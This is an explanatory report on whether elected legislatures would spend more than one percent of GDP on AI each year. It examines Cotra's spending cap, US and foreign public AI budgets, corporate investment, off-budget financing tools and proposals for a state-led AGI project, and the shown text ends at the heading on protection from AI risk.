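# Would Democracies Spend More Than One Percent of GDP on AI?

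## What is being asked, and why one percent of GDP?

Private companies currently design the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, pay for the computers that train and run them, and collect the revenue. Governments fund university research, buy AI products and regulate the industry to varying degrees, but shareholders and lenders pay most of the cost of building these systems. Some researchers and officials would like the state to pay much more of it. Their proposals range from public computing centres to a state-led AI project, which is a programme that a government starts and largely pays for to build the most capable AI systems.

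The largest of these proposals raise the question of whether an elected legislature would spend more than one percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) on AI every year, with no visible military threat to compel it. A visible military threat means a war, or an imminent attack by another state, that ordinary voters can recognize. The condition matters because democracies have raised very large sums quickly in wartime, so a parliament's spending on AI during a war would reveal little about what it would do in peace. One percent of GDP is roughly $310 billion a year for the United States, where most of the proposals and figures originate.

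### Where the threshold comes from

The figure entered the discussion through *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a published interview (Filan 2021), she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this measurable, she equated it with a tenfold acceleration of growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five or so.

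Cotra's method centered on the cost of a training run, the long computation in which a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. She first estimated how much computation a transformative model would need, using comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution. Her estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She then asked when somebody could afford that much computation, which depends on the price of computing, the efficiency of the algorithms, and the most anyone would spend on a single run. She capped that spending at one percent of GDP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes the cap as one percent of the largest country's GDP, which Cotra set with reference to megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

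Cotra estimated from past megaprojects that a government could devote about 0.75 percent of GDP a year to a single technical goal for about four years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than any of those projects, economically and strategically, so she raised the allowance to one percent a year for five years, or five percent of a year's GDP in total. The project would also have to fund researchers, experiments and smaller trial runs, and she assumed that the whole would cost about five times as much as the final training run. That caps the final run at one percent of a year's GDP. One percent is therefore both the cost of the final run and the yearly budget of the whole project, which is what a legislature would vote on.

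By Cotra's own account, the one percent figure should not be given much weight. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which announced the report, she warned that many inputs were still in flux and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She told Filan that some readers found the sum startlingly large, while others thought it far less than it would be rational to spend on such a technology. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called one percent "really high" and tried 0.1 percent instead, along with several other changes. Together, these changes moved the median date for transformative AI from 2052 to about 2065, a small shift for a model with such wide error bars. Nearly all the criticism Cotra received concerned the biological comparisons rather than the spending cap.

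The willingness to spend that Cotra describes depends on a condition that deserves more attention than it received. The people with the money must first believe they have a good shot at an extraordinary AI system. In a company, it can be enough for a founder and a board to believe this, but in a democracy a majority of legislators would have to believe it, or at least find it safe to vote as if they did.

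In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) has since reached a similar figure by an unrelated route. He estimates what it is worth paying to lower the chance that AI causes mass death. In most of his scenarios, at least one percent of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a one percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about five percent of GDP annually, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about four percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison is fair as economics but less useful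 for predicting a vote, because the four percent was lost output, which no legislature had to appropriate. Jones's figure is also for protection from AI, while Cotra's was for building it, but public money for either purpose would count towards the threshold.

### When the cap binds

Cotra's spending curve starts at $1 billion for the most expensive training run in 2025 and doubles every two years. She based the doubling time on the finances of the largest technology firms, which each held around $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more. A run costing in the low hundreds of billions therefore seemed possible by 2040. The ceiling also rises, because she assumed the economy grows by 3 percent a year after inflation.

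If US GDP in 2025 is about $31 trillion, the ceiling for that year is $310 billion. After *t* years the two quantities, in billions of dollars, are:

spending = 1 × 2^(t/2)

ceiling = 310 × 1.03^t

They are equal when t = ln 310 ÷ (½ ln 2 − ln 1.03), which is 5.74 ÷ 0.317, or about 18 years.

| Year | Largest training run ($ billion) | One percent of GDP ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 310 |
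| 2030 | 6 | 359 |
| 2035 | 32 | 417 |
| 2040 | 181 | 483 |
| 2043 | 512 | 528 |
| 2044 | 724 | 544 |

The cap starts to limit spending in the model in about 2043. After that, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* observes, the money available grows only as fast as GDP. Cotra counted in 2020 dollars, which makes the starting cap smaller and the date roughly a year earlier.

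The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Cotra gave Filan a later date, around 2050, because she was then assuming a doubling time of two and a half years and because spending in her spreadsheet slows as it nears the ceiling. With a doubling time of one year, the date was about 2035, and with three years it was 2070. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) adopted Cotra's threshold but fixed it at $233 billion, one percent of US GDP in 2021. If costs kept growing about threefold a year, the largest training run would pass that threshold in 2032. The paper's best guess, which allowed for a slowdown, was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected much slower growth. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared their answers with Cotra's inputs. The median forecast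 implied that spending on the largest run would double only about every eight years and would not reach the threshold this century. But the tournament's near-term spending forecasts were already too low by 2023.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was nearly right about willingness to spend but badly wrong about algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent she expected. With corrected inputs, a successor to her model predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human can do) around 2030. In the table above, the largest run of 2030 costs $6 billion, about a sixtieth of the ceiling.

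Cotra's one percent was a guess at the most that anyone would pay, and the technology may well cost much less. So anyone who asks a legislature for $310 billion a year has to explain what the money would buy beyond a training run.

### What the one percent counts

Claims about "spending one percent of GDP on AI" often conflate sums that differ by a factor of ten or more. The narrowest is spending on a single training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, stress that before the final run, companies also use computing power on experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Total AI spending includes this research as well as the data centres that serve customers. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz puts spending on AI infrastructure alone, most of it by companies, at 1.6 percent of US GDP. If the question were whether a rich democracy's whole economy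 would devote more than one percent of GDP to AI, the answer would already be yes.

Public spending is a separate question, and the literature is rather unclear about who would pay. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's work, describes the amount AI labs could spend on training rising to $1 trillion and beyond. Cotra based the growth of spending on company balance sheets but the ceiling on government programmes, so the argument shifts from private to public money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives a "Manhattan Project for AI" three features: the US government initiates it, private AI resources are consolidated, and total computing investment reaches a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. A project could have all three features even if companies paid for most of it.

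The question about legislatures concerns money they appropriate. Off-budget support (loans, guarantees, tax breaks, equity stakes and priority orders) can move much private capital without legislators directly appropriating the full amount. A $300 billion loan guarantee is a real commitment, but its expected cost to taxpayers may be a small fraction of its face value, so legislators find it easier to approve.

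The last confusion arises because politicians like to announce totals over several years, while economists compare yearly shares of GDP. A programme of $310 billion over ten years is worth about a tenth of one percent of GDP annually, which would be generous science funding but far below the threshold. The project Cotra had in mind, one percent of GDP for five years, would cost more than $1.5 trillion.

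### The threshold in dollars

The Bureau of Economic Analysis put US GDP at an annual rate of about $31 trillion in late 2025. One percent of that is about $310 billion a year. Spread across the country's roughly 134 million households, the cost averages about $2,300 per household per year, or about $11,500 over five years. Actual tax bills would vary greatly, and Congress could borrow the money and delay the taxes needed to repay it.

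The sum looks larger within the federal budget. Most federal spending is mandatory, which means it continues under standing law without a yearly vote, as Social Security pensions do. Congress votes each year on discretionary spending, which totals roughly $1.85 trillion. An AI programme costing one percent of GDP, or about $310 billion, would equal about a sixth of that total. Defence takes nearly half of it, so if legislators wanted to protect defence and hold the total steady, they would have to cut other discretionary spending, from medical research to air traffic control, by about a third.

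| | Share of GDP | In today's economy, per year | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 1% | $310 billion | $2,300 |
| Current US defence | about 3% | about $930 billion | $6,900 |
| Second World War, 1944 (Tunguz) | 37.8% | $11.7 trillion | $87,000 |

One percent of GDP is very large for a single peacetime programme with a technical goal, but far less than countries spend in total war. In 1944 the United States spent about one percent of its annual output on the war every ten days.

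A share of GDP measures political effort better than it measures computing power. One percent of British GDP is about £30 billion. If Parliament spent that much on AI, it would ask as much of its taxpayers, relative to their income, as Congress would by spending one percent of American GDP, but it could buy perhaps an eighth as many chips.

### Appropriations, budget authority and outlays

An appropriation is a law that lets a government agency commit a stated sum of public money for a stated purpose. The agency's budget authority is the sum it may commit, and its outlays are the cash it pays out, often years later.

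For an AI programme, the gap between budget authority and outlays could be wide. Suppose Congress appropriates $310 billion for data centres in a single year. The responsible department signs contracts with chip makers, builders and power companies, and pays them as they deliver. If the payments are spread evenly over five years, budget authority in the first year is one percent of GDP, but outlays are only $62 billion, or 0.2 percent. If Congress appropriates the same amount every year, outlays rise by $62 billion a year and reach $310 billion in the fifth year. Because the economy will have grown by then, that will be slightly less than one percent of GDP.

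Budget authority is the better measure of a legislature's willingness to spend because it records the decision itself, while outlays also depend on how fast contractors work. But a single year's figure can mislead. If Congress approved a huge sum in a moment of enthusiasm and agencies spent it over a decade, budget authority would exceed one percent of GDP that year, but the average over the decade would be well below it. To sustain the rate for five years through discretionary spending, Congress would have to approve the money five times, with at least two House elections during that period.

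## How much do governments spend on AI now, and does company money replace theirs?

The US government's budget authority for AI research is a few billion dollars a year, about a hundredth of the threshold. Other estimates of federal AI spending run up to about $91 billion because they count different things, and no agency publishes a total. The shares of GDP below assume a $31 trillion economy, as before. They are slightly too high because the economy has kept growing, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

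### The American counts

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the official figures for US government funding of AI research. The council is a White House body that coordinates the science agencies. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the president requested $1.83 billion for programmes devoted to AI research, down from an estimated $2.36 billion the year before. If AI research within programmes that have another main purpose, such as medical data or robotics, is included, the request was $2.8 billion, down from about $4.2 billion.

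These figures are budget requests, which Congress often ignores. The president proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest funder in the AI count, by more than half. But Congress gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, close to the previous year's $9.06 billion, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Actual spending on AI research in fiscal 2026 therefore probably exceeds $2.8 billion. Even if spending returned to the 2025 level, it would be 0.014 percent of GDP.

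The council counts only research and development, so it leaves out purchases of finished AI products, such as those the Army buys. The larger sums are in military purchases. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 gave autonomous systems their own line for the first time, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself. It is highly debatable whether a drone's airframe counts as AI spending. The Pentagon asked for far more for fiscal 2027.

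The largest figure comes from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Their combined potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of this, about fifty times the request for dedicated AI research.

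Potential value is the most that agencies could order over the whole life of a contract, which may run for many years. Most of it is in contracts that price each order separately. Agencies may never place those orders, and any they do place need money that Congress has appropriated. Denford and colleagues put the amount that agencies had actually committed at $7.2 billion, or just under $3 billion a year. A keyword search is also imprecise, because it misses an AI system described in the contract as "decision support" and counts the full value of a contract in which AI is a minor part.

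### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the programme that most resembles a national AI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department is to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

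The Genesis Mission was created by executive order, which cannot appropriate money, and it began without a defined budget. The White House gave the first large figure in July 2026, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The total covers research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities at more than 15 agencies, including 278 projects that the Energy Department selected. The announcement doesn't break it down by year. If agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be 0.016 percent of US GDP. Spread over five years, it would be about 0.003 percent a year.

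Most of this money does not appear to be new. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), it will come out of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027. The president's request for that year includes $655 million for AI at the NSF, less than in 2025, and would cut the agency's total budget to 55 percent below its 2026 level. The House Science Committee lists only two sums that Congress approved for AI work at the Energy Department: $150 million to prepare scientific data and $115 million for its nuclear security agency. Both were in the July 2025 tax and spending law, which passed before the mission existed, and together they come to less than a thousandth of one percent of GDP.

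In October the White House announced over $6 billion in science initiatives, including $2.4 billion for the Genesis Mission's consortium (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (IANS, 2026) reports that eleven companies, rather than the federal government, pledged the $2.4 billion in computing and technology, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The Energy Department's own awards that week were much smaller. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) lists $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

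| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI research (request) | $1.8 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.006% |
| All AI research (request) | $2.8 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.009% |
| AI contracts, sums committed | $7.2 billion | About 2½ years | 0.009% a year |
| Genesis Mission pledges | $5 billion | Not stated | 0.016% if spent in one year |
| Pentagon autonomous systems (request) | $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.04% |
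| Defence AI contracts, potential value | $90.7 billion | Many years | 0.29% if ordered in one year |
| The threshold | $310 billion | Each year | 1% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up counts some money twice. Even with that double counting, all AI research, the whole Pentagon line and all the Genesis pledges, counted in a single year, add up to about $21 billion. Congress would have to spend fifteen times that to reach one percent of GDP.

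### Other governments

South Korea is much closer to the threshold. In his November 2025 budget speech, President Lee Jae-myung asked the National Assembly for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's sum. Of this, 2.6 trillion won was for introducing AI in industry, public services and daily life, and 7.5 trillion was for training and infrastructure, including 15,000 advanced chips. The Assembly passed the budget in December with modest cuts. The request was nearly 0.4 percent of GDP, a share that would be about $115 billion a year in the United States. The AI label is broad, and some of the training and business support would probably have existed under another name. Still, an elected legislature roughly tripled its AI budget in one year, and the president's case for it was mainly economic.

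Japan's trade ministry budgeted about 1.23 trillion yen for semiconductors and AI in fiscal 2026, nearly four times as much as the year before. Most of the money is for chips, and about 390 billion yen is for AI itself, mainly Japanese models, data and robotics. The government had earlier promised more than 10 trillion yen for both industries by fiscal 2030, but that total includes loans and guarantees.

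Britain plans to spend less. Its June 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan, or about £500 million a year. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI from the EU's research and digital programmes, and member states add their own money. The Commission's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion, but the Commission expects most of that to come from companies. Unlike national parliaments, the EU would need nearly its whole budget to reach the one percent threshold. That budget, which includes farm subsidies and regional aid, is only a little over one percent of its members' combined income.

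China publishes no total for government spending on AI. In 2025, Bank of America analysts estimated that the state would supply up to 400 billion yuan of that year's AI investment, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. The central government budgeted about the same amount, 398 billion yuan, for all science and technology, so if the estimate is right, most of the AI money must have come from local governments, state-owned companies and state investment funds. By that estimate, the state spent well under one percent of GDP on AI even though it didn't need voters' approval.

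| | Public AI spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | 0.4% |
| China, 2025 (bank estimate) | up to 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| Japan, fiscal 2026, chips and AI | 1.23 trillion yen | 0.2% |
| Japan, fiscal 2026, AI only | 390 billion yen | 0.06% |
| United Kingdom | £500 million | 0.02% |
| EU institutions | €1 billion | 0.006% |

These governments define AI differently, so small gaps between their spending figures mean little. The gap between South Korea and the United States is too large for definitions to explain, even when the American total includes the Pentagon's drones.

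### What companies spend

American companies spend more than one percent of GDP on AI, but it is hard to say how much more. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that the national accounts have no line for AI. Analysts therefore have to infer the figure from official statistics on equipment and buildings or from company accounts.

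*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses official data to show that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as purchases of ordinary office computers. If the old average represents normal spending, the AI boom accounts for the remaining 1.2 percent of GDP, or about $370 billion a year.

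In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a study for Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) uses a stricter method and gets a lower figure, about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The study extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributes only spending above it to AI, then adds data-centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. Klein's figure is higher partly because it is from two quarters later, and investment was rising fast.

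Company accounts give higher figures. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The annual total equals about 2.3 percent of US GDP, but it covers worldwide spending and includes things like Amazon's warehouses. If about 70 percent of such spending takes place in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes, the domestic part is around $510 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. The four companies also increasingly lease data centres that other firms build, so Soto and colleagues warn that the headline figures could understate AI investment.

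A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 1 to 1.6 percent of GDP. This shows how large the spending is relative to the economy, not how much it adds to growth, because much of the equipment is imported. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend as much in about thirty hours as the president's entire 2026 request for AI research.

### Do companies leave a gap to fill?

Public totals may be low because companies already pay for AI, so legislators see no reason to. Official documents are consistent with this. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". According to AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026), a July 2026 White House report on science also describes large private investment as one of the forces now shaping research. The computing that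 companies pledged to the Genesis Mission directly substitutes for public spending, since agencies would otherwise have had to buy it or do without.

The budget figures are weak evidence that company money is displacing government money. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. The president's request for AI research fell by a third in one year, but so did the request for all federal computing research, from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Within that total, the request cut dedicated AI programmes by 22 percent and everything else by 35 percent. If company money were displacing government money, AI should have been cut more than fields such as cybersecurity research, which lost 40 percent. The administration was cutting science in general, and it partly protected AI.

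Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. South Korea and Japan have few companies that can invest on an American scale, and their governments spend more. The same may be true of China. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* cites a Stanford finding that private AI investment in the United States is 23 times China's. But Britain and most of the EU also lack such companies, and their governments spend very little. A shortage of private money seems to allow more public spending without causing it.

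Congress does sometimes subsidize profitable companies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over five years, mostly to bring semiconductor factories to the United States. Intel and its competitors were already investing heavily, but much of the world's advanced production was in Taiwan and South Korea, and legislators could see that too little of it was in the United States. AI companies, by contrast, build most of their data centres in the United States without such help, and legislators would find it awkward to vote to pay for more where residents oppose them. The CHIPS money was also only about 0.04 percent of GDP a year.

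I expect company money to replace government money least for work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as independent testing of their own models.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this kind of testing. The president's 2027 request would raise its budget by $16 million, to $27 million. No company is filling that gap, and the budget would still be tiny, so something other than company money must be keeping public spending low.

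### If private funding collapsed, or the state wanted control

The opposite argument is that governments would fund AI when private money ran out. Chang notes that investors are already watching for the spending to produce returns. If AI investment of about $370 billion a year fell by four fifths, replacing the loss would cost close to $300 billion, almost exactly the one-percent threshold, and few other events would create a gap that large.

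But a government would have little reason to fill the gap. The data centres and chips would survive a crash, and creditors would sell them cheaply, so the state could buy a lot of computing power for much less than one percent of GDP. Something similar happened to the fibre-optic networks that American telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. When the companies went bankrupt, other firms bought the cables at a fraction of their cost, and Congress did not take over the building programme. A crash would also persuade many legislators that AI had been oversold, just as tax revenue fell and the unemployed needed help.

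In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance data centres. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. A bailout was easy to rule out because no developer was failing. Sacks's reasoning would not apply to a crisis in which all the developers lost their funding together, and a threat to the banks that had lent to them would also change the politics. Even then, the government would probably offer loans and guarantees to keep lenders solvent, and companies could still stop building new data centres.

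Governments may also want public control of AI, which need not cost much. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Denford and colleagues recount that the defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its federal business. He used the government's power as a customer and needed no appropriation. Governments can also license, regulate or prohibit AI. Control becomes expensive only if the state wants to own the companies or build a rival to them.

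### Support outside appropriations

How much off-budget support costs, and how many votes it needs, depends on the instrument.

Loans are the simplest form. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget records a loan's expected lifetime cost instead of the amount lent. If the Treasury lent $300 billion to data-centre builders and expected to lose 5 percent after interest and repayments, the recorded cost would be $15 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP. Congress must authorize the programme and cover that cost, but officials then choose the borrowers without further votes. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The Next Web also mentions billions in financing for AI infrastructure from the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that supports American exporters. The law caps the bank's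 total lending at $135 billion, which is less than half of one percent of a year's GDP.

With a guarantee, private lenders supply the money and the government promises to repay them if the borrower defaults. The accounting is the same, but the risk is easier to overlook. Suppose the government guarantees $300 billion of debt, expects a tenth of it to default, and expects to recover 40 percent of what defaults. The expected loss is $18 billion before fees. If a crash makes half the debt default, the loss is $90 billion, five times what Congress voted for, and under the 1990 law the Treasury pays the difference automatically. South Korea's National Growth Fund is to provide 150 trillion won over five years for AI, chips and other strategic industries, half of it from bonds that the state guarantees. The fund's total financing is about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, but only a fifth of it is planned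 for AI.

Faster tax write-offs already help American AI companies. Normally a company deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profits over several years. The tax law of July 2025 permanently allows it to deduct the full cost at once. At the 21 percent corporate rate, deducting $300 billion of servers immediately saves $63 billion in tax, compared with about $13 billion in the first year under the ordinary schedule. If the companies have enough profit to use the deduction, the Treasury gives up about $50 billion that year, or 0.16 percent of GDP, and recovers most of it later, when they have no deductions left to claim on those servers. Congress's tax staff estimated the cost for all industries at about $363 billion over ten years. Congress had to pass the measure only once, and the Senate needed only a simple majority because it used reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and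 spending bills. The deduction has no cap, so its cost rises automatically with investment.

Equity stakes are harder to hide, because the budget generally records the purchase of shares at the full price. In August 2025 the US government still acquired about a tenth of Intel without a new vote in Congress, paying $8.9 billion from grants that Congress had already funded, mostly through the CHIPS and Science Act. This method works only while there are unspent grants to convert, so at $310 billion a year the government would need a new appropriation for almost every share it bought. The Intel stake also brought little control, since the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

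The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. Such an order could move chips from a commercial data centre to a federal one. Congress doesn't need to hold a new vote while the act is in force, but it must periodically renew most of the act. The government still has to pay for what it orders. The act also permits loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, from a fund that Congress finances. The fund can normally carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, about twenty-one hours of spending at one percent of GDP.

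## Who wants spending on this scale, and what would it buy?

Loans, tax breaks and priority orders mostly help companies do what they already want. A legislature that voted $310 billion a year for AI would need a purpose of its own. Advocates offer three: building the most capable systems, protecting people from them, and supporting the workers they displace. National security officials and some AI researchers favour a state-led project to build the systems, while economists and philosophers make most of the case for protection. Support for workers appeals to employers, unions and politicians of both parties.

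### A state-led AI project

The best-known official proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

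The commission asked for the executive branch to have the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority the government can give an order under the Defense Production Act. It did not say how much the programme should cost.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. As he describes it, the state would be a very large customer of existing companies and would not need its own laboratory.

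Two years later, Congress has ordered a study but has not funded such a programme. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a provision in the annual defence bill that required Pentagon leaders to form a panel on the military implications of AGI. Congress enacted the provision in December 2025. The panel must meet every quarter and report to Congress by the end of January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

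The commission's emphasis seems to have moved too. In the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the new national technology goal was "Quantum First" by 2030, and the proposals on AI chips concerned export controls. Another recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified. The 2026 AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, are also regulatory. The commission wants security reviews of Chinese AI models in sensitive uses, and wants exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China do not use up capacity that American buyers need. The second measure has much the same aim as the DX rating and would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

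Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI development whether or not anyone in Washington wanted to at the time. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating "trillions for chips and power". If that means at least $2 trillion over five years, it is at least $400 billion a year, or 1.3 percent of US GDP.

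Aschenbrenner expects a consensus to form as AI improves, first among scientists and executives and then among officials. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, would then convince the government that AI is a decisive military technology. Officials would conclude that startups cannot protect the technology from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control it. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture run like a defence contract. He describes this mainly as a prediction, although he also thinks the alternatives are worse.

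Aschenbrenner relies heavily on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials dismissed Covid-19, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Officials also neglected the atomic bomb at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi initially received only about $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was feasible. These cases show that a government can go quickly from indifference to enormous spending. But Covid was killing voters by the time Congress acted, and the full bomb effort began in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. Aschenbrenner's own scenario depends on officials coming to see AI as a matter of national survival. If a rival's programme led the public to see it that way too, the spending would be a response to a military threat, which this question excludes.

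Investment could also reach the trillions without Congress. At their 2026 pace, the four largest American technology companies would spend a trillion dollars on buildings and equipment in under a year and a half.

### When would a crash programme work?

Extra money speeds up research only if there are well-defined problems to spend it on. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), say a field that meets this condition is on the "runway", meaning that researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the remaining work into engineering tasks for many teams to do at once. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to pay people to build.

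Governments can misjudge whether research has reached the point where a large engineering budget could produce AGI. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of something like AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency wrongly believed it had reached that point. They also allow that there may never be such a point, if AGI turns out to need one final insight that large engineering budgets cannot buy.

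In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that the field had not yet reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. By that test, the field has since reached the runway, or at least investors believe it has. But Levin and Maas also imagined a crash programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which private companies effectively could not fund. A public programme costing one percent of GDP would now be smaller than the American AI boom, which adds about $370 billion a year to private investment. The private spending that suggests a crash programme could work also suggests that companies are already running one with shareholders' money.

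In July 2025, Epoch AI calculated what a national project could buy with the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA during Apollo at their peaks. It puts those peaks at 0.4 percent and 0.8 percent, worth about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025. Both are below one percent, and Levin and Maas put Apollo's peak at only 0.4 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that a US government project could carry out a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, and about two years ahead of the trend. Epoch AI settled on this figure after making two estimates. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with four fifths going to computing hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. If all the chips then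 work on one training run for 100 days, at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second assumes that the project gathers most of the AI computing power in the United States, equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which gives 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thinks gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, if the government used its priority powers to direct equipment and electricity to the project.

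By the first method, which scales in proportion to the budget, $310 billion a year would buy about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations. Much of the gain comes from pooling computers that companies would buy anyway. Epoch AI estimates that this consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year. Three years of its Apollo-scale budget come to $732 billion, almost exactly what the four companies expect to invest in 2026, though their total includes warehouses and foreign data centres. Epoch AI assumes ample political support, so its calculation is not evidence that Congress would vote for the money. It also lists practical obstacles, including the time that smaller test runs take and the effect of so much demand on chip prices.

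### Protection from AI risk

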